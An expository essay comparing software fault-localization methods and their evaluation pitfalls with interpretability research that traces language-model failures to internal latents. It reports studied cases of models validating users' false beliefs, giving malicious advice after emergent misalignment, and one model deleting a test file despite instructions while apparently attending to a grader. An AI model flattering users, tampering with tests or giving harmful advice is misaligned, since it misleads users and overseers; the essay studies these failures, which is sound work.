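# Judging interpretability-based debugging by fault-localization standards

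## Fault localization in software and the blaming of internal concepts in models

Fault localization is the step in debugging where someone finds the part of a system responsible for a failure. In software, the failure is a wrong output or a crash, and the part responsible is usually a line or a function. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models, has begun to support a similar search. When a chatbot gives a false or harmful answer, researchers look for an internal concept to blame, meaning a pattern of activity that they interpret as representing something such as deceit or a city. Since the early 2000s, software engineers have compared fault-localization tools on programs with known faults, and have learned how easily such comparisons mislead. Claims that an internal concept caused a model's failure could be tested in the same way.

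### From a failing test to a ranked list

Software engineers distinguish a defect from its symptoms. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016), a survey of the field, uses the definitions from an engineering standard. A fault is an incorrect step or definition in the code, an error is the wrong value produced when the faulty code runs, and a failure is the wrong output that someone sees.

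*Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization* (Jones, Harrold and Stasko, 2002) introduces Tarantula, a fault-localization tool, with a thirteen-line example program. The program, mid(), reads three numbers x, y and z and prints the middle one. Line 7 should copy x into the result but copies y. The program passes five of six tests and fails on the input 2, 1, 3, where it prints 1 instead of 2.

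A programmer who sees this failure does not yet know that line 7 is wrong, but does know which tests passed and failed, and has a record of which lines each test ran, called coverage. The failing test ran lines 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 13. Passing tests also ran every one of these lines, so ruling out the lines that appear in a passing test would rule out all of them, including line 7. For example, the input 3, 3, 5 makes the program run line 7, but the output is correct because x and y are equal and copying the wrong one makes no difference.

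Tarantula tolerates such accidents. It gives each line a suspiciousness score, which rises with the share of failing tests that ran the line and falls with the share of passing tests that ran it. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, give the scores for mid():

| Lines | Passing tests that ran them | Ran in the failing test | Suspiciousness | Rank |
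|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (the fault) | 1 of 5 | yes | 0.83 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | yes | 0.71 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | yes | 0.63 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 13 | 5 of 5 | yes | 0.5 | 7 |
| 5, 8 to 12 | 0 to 2 of 5 | no | 0 | 13 |

The programmer reads down the list and, in this example, reaches the faulty line first. Lines 1, 2, 3 and 13 ran in every test, so the test results can't be used to distinguish them. All four get rank 7, the largest number of lines the programmer might have to read to reach any one of them. The list doesn't explain the fault, so the programmer still has to look at line 7 and see that it copies the wrong variable.

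Engineers call this family of methods spectrum-based fault localization, and it is a common part of automated program repair, according to *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026). Faults in many programs can now be found more directly, by just reading the source code. AI agents found between 98.2 and 99.9% of planted faults this way in the experiments of *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026). A language model has no such text to read, because its behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, called weights, which nobody wrote as instructions. An investigator is therefore in roughly the same position as Tarantula's users, with a set of runs, a verdict on each, and a record of what was active during each one.

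### Blaming a concept inside a chatbot

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), working at OpenAI, studied a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For example, a chatbot with this fault might agree with a user that a parked car outside proves the government is watching the house. They sampled the model repeatedly on the same prompts and collected 148 pairs of answers, each with one undesirable answer, which serves as the failing test, and one appropriate answer, which serves as the passing test.

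In a language model, the record of what was active starts with the activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token, or short piece of text. Researchers first hoped that single neurons would match single concepts, but they quickly gave that up, as *The Story So Far*, an overview of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts. A common substitute is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a combination of directions called latents. It has many latents, but only a few are active at a time. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an autoencoder with two million latents.

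Ablation is the direct way to find out which of the two million latents is to blame for a bad answer. One sets a latent's contribution to its average over many prompts, runs the model again, and sees how much less probable the bad answer has become. Doing this separately for two million latents would take too much computation, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimated the result by attribution. The estimate multiplies how far the latent's activity lies from its average by how sensitive the answer's probability is to a small change in that direction. One calculation of the sensitivities serves all latents, but the estimate goes wrong where sensitivity changes a lot between the latent's actual activity and its average. They then subtracted the attribution for the appropriate answer from the attribution for the undesirable one, averaged the difference over the pairs, ranked the latents by the result,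 and kept the top 100 as suspects.

They tested the list by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. They subtracted the listed latents from the misbehaving model, added them to a separate, well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. Many of the 100 latents shifted behavior as predicted. The top-ranked latent also had the strongest effect when added, increasing undesirable validation by 40%. It ranked first again in another experiment, on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information.

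Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this latent "provocative". They based the name on the words it makes more likely ("outrage", "screaming"), the texts that activate it most, which GPT-5 summarized as long political argumentation, and the incendiary answers that steering with it produced. The name is an interpretation, and other readers might have chosen another. Line 7 of mid() needs no such label because its text is the instruction that the computer carries out. *The Story So Far* gives the example of a latent that researchers took to mean "God" but that might respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no visible connection to religion.

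### What corresponds to what

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied Tarantula's fault-localization formula and two related formulas to neural networks that classify images. It treated a neuron as a statement, an activation above a fixed threshold as coverage, and a misclassified image as a failed test. It selected a group of top-ranked neurons rather than a single one, on the ground that a network's decision adds up contributions from many neurons. In language models, more kinds of components could take the place of the statement, including the attention head, which moves information from one token to another.

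| In a program | In a model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Latent, attention head or weight | A latent exists only after someone has trained an autoencoder |
| Test with an expected output | Prompt whose answer a person or a model grades | Many different answers are acceptable, and graders make mistakes |
| Coverage: the line ran or did not | Activation: how strongly the unit responded | Activity comes in degrees, and inactivity can matter |
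| Suspiciousness score | Attribution, or a score computed from activations | Attribution estimates an effect; a coverage score records an association |
| Patch | Edit to the weights, or retraining | The units that get the blame may be poor places for the edit |

The row about tests may be the loosest match. For Jones and colleagues, a test passes when the actual output equals the expected output, and anyone can work out the expected output of mid() by hand. Complete specifications are rare in ordinary software too, as de Souza and colleagues note, but programmers can usually state the right output for a particular input. Even that is hard in the parked car example. A good answer might contradict the user, ask what else happened, or suggest talking to somebody, so whether an answer passes depends on a rubric and on whoever applies it. A lenient grader marks failing runs as passing, which changes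 every score computed from them.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing got both a bad answer and a good one from the same prompt by chance, and the activations over the prompt are identical in both cases. A Tarantula-style count over the prompt would therefore give each latent the same record for pass and fail, and all the latents would tie in the ranking. Their attribution can separate the two cases only because it also takes into account which answer followed.

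Coverage is also harder to define for a model than for a program. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a latent may be weakly active on a wide range of text. Eniser and colleagues solved this with a threshold, but a different threshold gives a different coverage record. Coverage also rules out fewer suspects in a model. The failing run of mid() touched seven lines, whereas in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which compares the internal units of the small open model Gemma-2-2B, between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents received a nonzero attribution score on a single example. A latent can also contribute to a failure by being less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes latents that became less active after training on bad advice, and links them causally to good behavior. Tarantula gives a score of zero to any line that no failing test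 runs, so it would rank a latent last if the failure depended on that latent being inactive.

The row about statements has the widest consequences for scoring. The thirteen lines of mid() don't depend on Tarantula, and every tool ranks the same thirteen. Gemma-2-2B can be divided into 234 components, 239,616 neurons, or 425,984 latents under one published set of autoencoders. A rank of 100 is poor among the components and excellent among the latents. A different autoencoder would give a different list, and the responsible concept may be missing from it. In transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a case in which the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. A tool that translates activations into sentences produced text about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder yielded no latent for awareness of a grader,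 and Anthropic suspects that it was too small to have learned one. A program fault can also be missing from the list of statements, since it can consist of code that nobody wrote, but then the gap is in the program rather than the tool.

Researchers could avoid the problem by ranking heads or weights, which are parts of the model regardless of the tool used to study it. But they would learn very little about what went wrong from seeing which weight ranked highest.

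A programmer who has found the faulty line fixes the bug by changing that line. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same holds for neurons in three code-writing models that kept producing outdated library calls. It ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the failure, then by how well they could carry a correction. The top groups from the two rankings shared only about a quarter to a third of their neurons (a Jaccard index of 0.15 to 0.20). Finding the cause of a failure and finding where to fix it are therefore partly separate tasks.

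### Two statements of the aim

A proposal on an online forum makes "debuggability" the goal of interpretability as a whole, and so offers one account of what it would take for the comparison with debugging to hold. The proposal comes amid a dispute over method. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress, and *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the hope of fully understanding how networks work. Debuggability would give both camps the same target, in stages of increasing difficulty.

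The first stage is localization. In its strong form, an investigator can determine, for a limited and precisely described set of inputs, whether the behavior ever occurs without the suspected mechanism and whether the mechanism is ever active without the behavior, and can produce inputs that demonstrate any such case. The second stage is intervention, a change to the mechanism that, on those inputs, removes the behavior and damages nothing else. The last stage is certification, a proof that covers every input in the set, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample.

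The program mid() is small enough to meet the whole demand. Its output is wrong exactly when line 7 runs and x differs from y. On the input 3, 3, 5, line 7 runs and the output is still correct. Replacing y with x on that line removes all failures and leaves every other path unchanged, which a reader can confirm for all inputs by checking each branch. Nobody can do anything comparable for a chatbot, and the proposal does not claim to prove that a model will never cause harm. It aims for narrower guarantees, like those engineers can give for one routine in a web browser even though they cannot promise that the browser will never crash. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) is a step in this direction. It proves that the circuit it extracts, a small subnetwork responsible for a behavior such as recognizing an African crocodile, is stable, and it leaves out components that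 are not. This certifies the localization but not what the network will do after a repair.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper from May, base their standards on science instead of formal proof. They require claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable by a targeted intervention, reproducible, with the same mechanism appearing across runs and under changed inputs, and predictive of where the model will fail. Debugging depends above all on falsifiability. It needs a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and a clear criterion of success, and Lee and colleagues judge that many current interpretations fall short. They write that "the debugging analogy collapses" when, as often happens, intervening on a feature changes several behaviors at once, works on one input but fails on a similar one, or turns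 out to be one of several interventions with the same effect.

In one reported success, strengthening latents for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, improved a model's code where the task called for them. But a latent for refusing requests, which researchers identified on chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets them all. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and a "no" for reproducibility. Lee and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgment, without a measurement for each one.

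Their example of a claim that the evidence leaves open involves a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that responds to "doctor" and one that responds to "male" would behave identically on those data, just as lines 1, 2, 3 and 13 of mid() tie because every test runs all four. A programmer breaks such a tie, where possible, with a new test that runs one line and not the other. Similarly, a sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

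The two statements of the aim differ on what to do when no test can decide between candidate causes. Lee and colleagues consider an explanation defective if several features influence the same behavior and there is no principled way to pick out the true mechanism. Under the debuggability proposal, a model may have redundant pathways and no single privileged cause, and any explanation that suffices for control on the chosen inputs is acceptable, provided that a search for counterexamples would expose a bypass.

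## Deciding what counts as the cause of a model failure

Researchers score a tool's ranking by comparing it with an answer key. The key for mid() is obvious because the function has one faulty line, which is also the line to change. Most real faults are less clear-cut, and whoever writes the key has to make choices that can raise or lower a tool's score even if the tool doesn't change.

### Three assumptions in software experiments

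Software researchers often make three assumptions about bugs. They assume that the place where programmers fixed a bug is the place that caused it. They also assume that a programmer who has reached one faulty statement understands the whole bug, so the count of inspected statements can stop there. Finally, they assume that the fault lies in a single stretch of code. Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues measured the effects of these assumptions in *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* (2023). They reviewed 63 papers on automated debugging from 2017 to mid-2022 and found that 55% of the experiments made at least one of the assumptions.

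Soremekun and colleagues give an example from the spam filter SpamAssassin in which the fix differs from the cause. A function copies a message into a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory. Line 3 reserves the buffer, and line 6 limits how far the function may copy. For messages of a certain length that end in a line break, the function writes past the end of the buffer. Subtracting 4 from the limit on line 6 stops the overflow, but Soremekun and colleagues put the root cause at line 3, which should have reserved enough memory for the whole message. A tool that ranks line 6 first therefore succeeds if the answer key is the fix but fails if it is the root cause.

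Some programmers would dispute this diagnosis, since fixed buffers are common in C and a limit that is too high is itself a mistake. Their disagreement is a good reason to record which cause was chosen.

The assumption that a fault has a single location causes problems when the fault is in several places. For example, a function that turns a percentage into a letter grade gives an A to any student whose score falls exactly on the threshold for a B, C or D, because three comparisons use "greater than" where they need "greater than or equal to". A tool that finds one of the three comparisons gets full credit, but correcting only that one leaves the grades wrong at the other two thresholds.

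Soremekun and colleagues then scored 19 localization techniques on 352 bugs from 46 C programs, with and without the assumptions. Eighteen of the techniques were suspiciousness formulas, including Tarantula's. The other was dynamic slicing, which works backward from the wrong output through the statements that helped compute it. The score was the share of the program that a programmer would not have to read. The average score was 0.81 with the assumptions and 0.71 without them, an overstatement of 13%. The largest overstatement was 38%, for one formula that scored 0.82 with all three assumptions and 0.60 without them. Without the assumptions, a programmer using that formula would have to read 40% of the statements instead of 18%.

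They also asked 76 people which diagnoses they preferred. They describe the participants as professional developers, although about 30% were students and 12% researchers. Without being told about the assumptions, 63 of the 76 preferred a diagnosis that listed every faulty location to one that listed a single location. The choice between root cause and fix was much closer, at 41 to 35. Perhaps people who just want the program to work only need to know where to change it.

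Automated repair tools benefited more from being given the root cause than the location of the original fix. Soremekun and colleagues tested two such tools on bugs whose cause and fix did not overlap. The tools produced 32 repairs in total when given the location of the root cause, and 4 when given the location of the fix. A patch counted as a repair if it passed all the tests, though such a patch can still be incorrect.

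Some of the root causes in that experiment came from Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, who paid eleven professional programmers and one researcher to debug 27 real errors in the Unix tools find and grep. Working separately, the participants gave essentially the same locations and diagnosis for each error. Their patches varied much more, and although 97% passed the failing test, only 63% passed a code review.

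In one of these errors, a search for files less than two days old returned files exactly two days old. The program calls a function that reads the minus sign in "-2" and moves a pointer past it, so when the program calls the function again, it reads only "2". Among the correct patches, one moves the pointer back after the first call, one gives the first call a copy of the pointer, and another gives a copy to a different function. There was one diagnosis but several places to fix the error, so the diagnosis is a more consistent standard for judging answers. However, the sample was only twelve people, and they had source code to read. Such agreement would be harder to expect about a chatbot.

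### Where emergent misalignment comes from

One failure of language models shows how many different things can defensibly be called the cause. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

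The training data is the obvious candidate for the cause. Models that Wang and colleagues trained on correct answers to the same kinds of questions did not become misaligned. When they mixed good and bad answers in a set of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, or 75% of the code answers were insecure.

But a model can become misaligned without a dataset of bad examples. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. When the grader rewarded wrong advice, the model became misaligned too. Here the fault lies in the training setup, so searching a dataset for bad answers would turn up none.

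One can also call the change in the weights the cause, since fine-tuning changes nothing else. That change can be very small. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues that reproduced the effect by training only a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, which is about the smallest trainable addition to a matrix.

Finally, the cause can be an internal concept. Wang and colleagues ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and compared the average activity of 2.1 million latents. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model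 misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. In both cases, they limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation that connects these levels. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also picks up the rest of their behavior. If that is right, the data, the weights and the latent are successive steps in one causal chain, and it makes little sense to ask which is the real cause, though one can still ask which of them a particular repair needs to change.

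| Level | What one could name as the cause | Repair that it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Wrong answers among the training examples | Remove or correct them before the next training run |
| Training setup | A grader that rewards wrong answers | Rewrite the grader and train again |
| Weights | The change that fine-tuning made | Undo the change, or train further on good examples |
| Concept | The toxic persona latent | Subtract it while the model runs, or monitor it |

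For monitoring, the latent may be the more useful cause to identify, because its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

A successful repair does not show that its target was the cause. Wang and colleagues took the model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead reduced misalignment to 0.5%, although health advice had played no part in causing the problem. An investigator who inferred the cause from the second repair would look for the fault in health advice rather than in code.

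Of the two retrained models, the one trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. Both repairs worked if the failure is only malicious answers to ordinary questions, but the health advice repaired only part of it if the failure includes insecure code. So anyone writing an answer key also has to specify which failure it is for.

Even at the level of concepts, the answer key needs to list more than one cause. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm and satire. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a satire latent did increase them. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behavior matched any single latent.

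Wang and colleagues had an easier case than most investigators will have. They already knew about the failure, a model could grade it, and they had a copy of GPT-4o from just before the brief training that caused it. They looked for what changed between the two copies. Without a well-behaved copy, an investigator has to compare the model with something else, which can lead to a different cause. For instance, if the investigator compared the misaligned GPT-4o with a model never trained on text about villains, the original training text would be part of the cause.

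### When something is missing

About 30% of fixes to real software faults only add code. If a programmer forgot to check for an empty list, there is no faulty line for a tool to find, and a ranking of lines can at best put the lines around the missing check near the top. Scoring can still be possible, as the error in find shows. The patch that moves the pointer back only adds code, so by that standard the fault is an omission. Yet Böhme and colleagues derived the relevant locations from the participants' answers, including the line that moves the pointer forward. An answer key for an omission can therefore list the existing lines that someone would need to see to notice the gap.

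When a model fails because something is missing, it matters whether the missing thing exists anywhere in the model. Sometimes it exists but was inactive, like the helpful-assistant latents that OpenAI studied. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much their activity increased, which would put these latents at the bottom. Ranking by the size of the change in either direction would move them up, as long as there is a well-behaved run or model to compare with.

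Sometimes a model fails because it never learned something, so there is no faulty latent to find. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a drug released after its training data ended, and it invents a dose. Many latents will be active while it does so, perhaps including one for medicine and one for confident statements, and any method that scores latents will rank one of them first. Subtracting that latent may even stop the chatbot from inventing a dose, much as the lower limit stopped the overflow in SpamAssassin. But the model still won't know the dose, and ranking its concepts can't identify the missing fact. The same is true of a coding agent that deletes files because it never learned to check for a backup.

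When the cause of a failure is not among the listed candidates, the correct answer is "none of these". A method can return that answer only if it sets a minimum score that a candidate must reach, and an experiment can test this only if it includes some failures of this kind.

Recording something other than activity can also help. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, describe a bug in Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library. A function merges three layers of a model into one to save time, but leaves the old three in place. If a user then fine-tunes the model, the training can attach to the old layers, which no longer affect the output. The training finishes without an error message, and the model behaves exactly as before. The bug shows up in the unused layers, which still receive updates, rather than in any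 active component. Their tool measures, among other things, how each component's weights are updated during training.

### Several valid answers in neural-network programs

Software engineers who study neural network training programs have tried to write answer keys that list more than one correct answer. Anyone who writes such a program chooses a learning rate, a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and many other settings. A bad choice produces a poor model, and there are usually several ways to improve it.

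In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared four tools that look for bad settings, using 13 planted faults and 9 from Stack Overflow questions. They measured recall, the share of faults in the answer key that a tool identified, and precision, the share of a tool's suggestions that were in the key. With one accepted answer per fault, the best average recall was only 0.31, from DeepFD, and the best average precision was only 0.23, from Neuralint.

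They then looked for other answers using a search they call neutrality analysis. It starts from the faulty program and changes one setting at a time. Because training involves chance, the search trains each variant ten times and averages the results. It adds any variant that does at least as well as the known fix to the key as an alternative answer. It then makes further changes to the five best variants that do no worse than their predecessors, and continues for up to 48 hours. The search found an average of 69 alternatives per planted fault and 28 per real one, but none for four of the faults.

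With the larger answer key, DeepFD's recall rose to 0.61 and Neuralint's rose from 0.22 to 0.39. The other two tools gained 0.05 or less, and the ranking of the four stayed the same. Some of the rise is automatic, because Humbatova and colleagues compared each tool's output with whichever accepted answer gave the highest recall. One planted fault had 291 alternatives, and random guesses would also score higher against such a key. Scoring random guesses the same way would show how much of the improvement goes beyond this effect.

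A bigger difficulty is that the search finds repairs that may have nothing to do with the cause. In a program that sorts news stories into categories, the planted fault was a wrong activation function, the formula that determines how strongly a unit responds to its input. Neuralint suggested changing the loss function and scored zero. After the neutrality analysis, it got full marks because that change worked as well as the known fix. The new score is fair if the user wants a better model, but the suggestion still misidentified the cause, since nobody had touched the loss function. Accepting every successful repair is a lenient version of the assumption that the fix shows the cause.

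In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) gave the same 22 faults to GPT-4, now an old language model, which read each program and listed possible faults. Its average recall was 0.84 with one accepted answer and 0.91 with the alternatives, far above the four older tools. Its precision was lower, at 0.39 and 0.46. GPT-4 offered about 6.5 suggestions per fault, and a long list is more likely to include the right one. With one accepted answer, it named every planted fault but only 62% of the real ones. In a preliminary test, Kim and colleagues also told GPT models which settings were faulty before asking for a repair, and the repairs hardly changed, so even perfect localization would have helped little there.

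Jahan and colleagues took a different approach with their tool, DEFault++, which diagnoses faults in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They planted faults in seven small transformers, one at a time, and discarded those that had no measurable effect on performance. This produced 5,556 labeled training runs, half of them faulty. Each faulty run has one correct category out of 12, most of which name a component, and one correct root cause out of the 45 that the categories contain. A tool can therefore get credit for finding the right component even if it is wrong about the cause. Some different changes also count as the same root cause. For example, three projections prepare the input for the attention mechanism, and setting any one of them to zero counts as the same root cause.

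Measured against this key, DEFault++ had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, of 0.85 or higher for both categories and root causes in both transformer types tested. It had the most trouble telling apart root causes within those three projections, because several of these causes disturb the model in similar ways. In a study, 21 developers chose the correct repair 57.1% of the time without the tool and 83.3% of the time with it. This is better evidence of usefulness than a score against a key. However, it concerns programming mistakes in models of at most 125 million parameters, and other failures, such as a chatbot flattering its users, can occur without any mistake in the code.

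### Writing the key before the search

A researcher can settle most of these questions by writing a few sentences before running the tool. The sentences should state the level at which the answer lies (data, training setup, weights or concept), which answers are acceptable, and what repair the answer is for. Starting with the repair is easiest because it determines much of the rest.

The model trained on insecure code became misaligned. If the plan is to clean its training data, the cause should be identified at the level of the data, and the acceptable answers are the insecure examples. A tool's score should depend on how many of these examples it finds, because finding one is not enough. In the experiment with health advice, even a dataset that was three-quarters correct produced misalignment.

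If the plan is to steer the model while it runs, the cause should be identified at the concept level, and the answer key has to specify the autoencoder whose latents it lists. An acceptable answer could be any latent whose subtraction reduces malicious responses by an agreed amount without making the model incoherent, and one such latent may be enough. The test should use new prompts, because Wang and colleagues chose their ten latents by steering, and steering again on the same prompts would mostly confirm that choice. The key should also allow for no latent qualifying.

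An answer key written after the investigation is too easy to satisfy. Investigators could call whatever they found the cause, whether it was a latent for sarcasm, the toxic persona latent, a batch of insecure code or a change in one weight matrix. With so many defensible answers, almost any tool would appear to have found the cause.

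## Choosing failures whose cause is known

The cause of a failure is easiest to identify when the researcher planted it. Someone who changes a plus sign to a minus sign in a working program knows which line is at fault, and can repeat this kind of change thousands of times. Natural faults, which arise in ordinary development or training, are harder to collect, and somebody has to work out the cause of each one. Researchers have therefore tested most localization tools on planted faults. But a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, or may suit one kind of tool better than another.

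### Ten comparisons of software tools

Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, tested whether artificial faults are a good guide to real ones. Earlier papers had compared localization techniques in pairs and reported, for example, that a formula called Ochiai beats one called Tarantula. Most of the faults in those papers were artificial, and most of the real ones came from one small numerical program. Pearson and colleagues took ten of these claims, covering seven techniques, and reimplemented each technique so that differences in programming could not affect the results.

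Five of the techniques calculate suspiciousness from coverage, as Tarantula does. MUSE and Metallaxis instead use mutation, making one small change to the program at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and rerunning the tests. A statement becomes more suspicious if changing it affects the failing tests, and less so if changing it affects the passing ones.

The real faults came from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects. For each bug, Pearson and colleagues took the corrected program and planted artificial faults in the statements that the developers had corrected. They kept only faults that the project's tests detected and that they could analyze in the available computing time, which left 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones. For each fault they computed the EXAM score, which is the rank of the faulty statement divided by the number of statements,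 so lower is better.

On the artificial faults, seven of the ten published claims held, but only three of these differences were more than negligible. In all three, another technique outperformed Tarantula. On the real faults, none of the ten claims held. Four were reversed, and the other six comparisons showed no significant difference.

| Technique | Based on | Mean EXAM score, artificial faults | Mean EXAM score, real faults |
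|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | Mutation | 0.0432 | 0.0753 |
| Op2 | Coverage | 0.0503 | 0.0476 |
| DStar | Coverage | 0.0510 | 0.0404 |
| Ochiai | Coverage | 0.0514 | 0.0405 |
| Barinel | Coverage | 0.0562 | 0.0416 |
| Tarantula | Coverage | 0.0569 | 0.0429 |
| MUSE | Mutation | 0.0781 | 0.2061 |

Metallaxis came first on artificial faults and second to last on real ones. The way the researchers planted the faults explains part of this. If a planted fault turned a+b into a-b, one of the changes a mutation technique like Metallaxis tries will turn it back. All the failing tests then pass, and the statement gets a very high score. Almost no real fault can be undone by a single change like this.

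Metallaxis also did badly on statements it could not mutate, such as a "return" whose deletion would stop the program from compiling. About 10% of the real faults involved such statements, and Metallaxis ranked them last, which pulled down its average. When Pearson and colleagues instead ranked the seven techniques against each other on each fault and averaged those ranks, Metallaxis came first on the real faults. It usually does slightly better than the coverage techniques but sometimes does far worse.

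The smaller number of real faults does not explain the disagreement. Pearson and colleagues averaged the results for artificial faults that belonged to the same real fault, which left 310 data points, and the differences on artificial faults were still significant. When they considered only real faults confined to a single line, which should resemble artificial faults most closely, they still found no significant relationship between the two rankings.

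In a further analysis of 395 real faults, most of the variation in scores came from differences between the faults. Among the coverage techniques, the choice of formula made almost no difference. The choice of faults for a test set may therefore affect the scores more than the choice of formula.

### Where the answers in Defects4J come from

Real faults also need a record of which statements are faulty. Defects4J has a faulty and a corrected version of the program for every bug. Developers often make other edits in the same commit as a fix, so three of Pearson's co-authors used automated tools and their own reading to reduce each fix to the smallest patch that they agreed preserved the intent of the original. Pearson and colleagues then counted a statement as faulty if the patch changed it, except for trivial items such as import lines and braces.

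This key assumes that the fault is where the fix was made, one of the assumptions that Soremekun and colleagues questioned. Pearson and colleagues relaxed this assumption for patches that only add code by listing every place where the new code could have gone. In one bug in Google's Closure compiler, the developers had left out a check that could go before, between or after two existing checks, so a tool got credit for pointing to any of the three places.

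The tests in Defects4J may be a bigger problem than the patches. A coverage technique needs at least one failing test, and Defects4J supplies one for every bug. In *Revisiting Defects4J for Fault Localization in Diverse Development Scenarios*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced the history of 1,655 of these tests across 809 bugs. Developers had written 55% of the tests and modified another 22% after the bug was reported.

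For example, a user reported that a library for reading command-line options mistook the value "-something" for an option. No test failed at the time. A developer later fixed the bug and included a new test, BugCLI51Test, in the patch. The test's author already knew what was wrong and could write it to target the faulty code directly. Someone trying to locate the bug on the day of the report would not have had this test.

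Rafi and colleagues then ran four coverage techniques on the programs and tests as they were just before each bug was reported. Among the 118 bugs whose tests developers had later modified, Ochiai ranked a faulty statement first for 49 with the Defects4J version, but for only 3 with the earlier version. The average rank of the first faulty statement went from 714 to 2,965.

Modified tests can't fully explain the decline, because results also got worse for 105 bugs whose tests developers hadn't changed. In that group, the number of bugs for which Ochiai ranked the faulty code first fell from 10 to 2. Rafi and colleagues found that developers had sometimes changed the surrounding test code instead, such as a setup routine that runs before every test.

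### Leftover digits in damaged weights

A planted fault in a model can contain unintended clues. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) studied a new repair method in which a language model reads another network's weights and writes code that edits them. One of the networks was SmolVLM-256M, a small model that answers questions about images. Aluguvelly trained it to say whether a circle was left of, right of, above or below a square, and then damaged 0.7% of its weights.

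Aluguvelly damaged the model by multiplying a quarter of the rows in one weight matrix by factors between about 0.5 and 2, adding random noise to weights in the part that processes images, and reversing the signs of some weights in the part that processes language. An AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, then received the damaged model and sixteen labeled examples, and could get a limited number of accuracy scores for the repairs it tried. It did not receive an undamaged copy or the location of the damage.

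In six sessions on three versions of the model, the agent raised average accuracy from 38.5% to 83.9%, slightly above the 83.3% the models scored before the damage. It changed only damaged weights and returned all of the roughly 1.77 million rescaled weights to their exact original values. The agent achieved what looks like nearly perfect fault localization without needing to know what any of the weights did.

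The developers of SmolVLM published its weights as 16-bit numbers. The files in the experiment stored them as 32-bit numbers, so the last sixteen bits of every healthy weight were zero. Aluguvelly calculated the rescaling and the noise in 32-bit arithmetic, so only damaged weights had nonzero values in those bits.

If someone raises certain prices by 37% on a list of whole-dollar prices, the odd cents show which ones changed. Dividing those prices by 1.37 turns them all back into whole dollars, which shows the size of the increase. The agent found each row's factor in much the same way. A fixed script that does this arithmetic gained 40.6 points, compared with the agent's 45.3.

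Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits. This changed each weight by at most 0.4%, and the model gave the same answer as before to every test question, so the fault still caused the same failures. But the agent could no longer repair it. In five of the six sessions it made no edit, and in the sixth it edited healthy weights. Average accuracy went from 38.5% to 38.8%.

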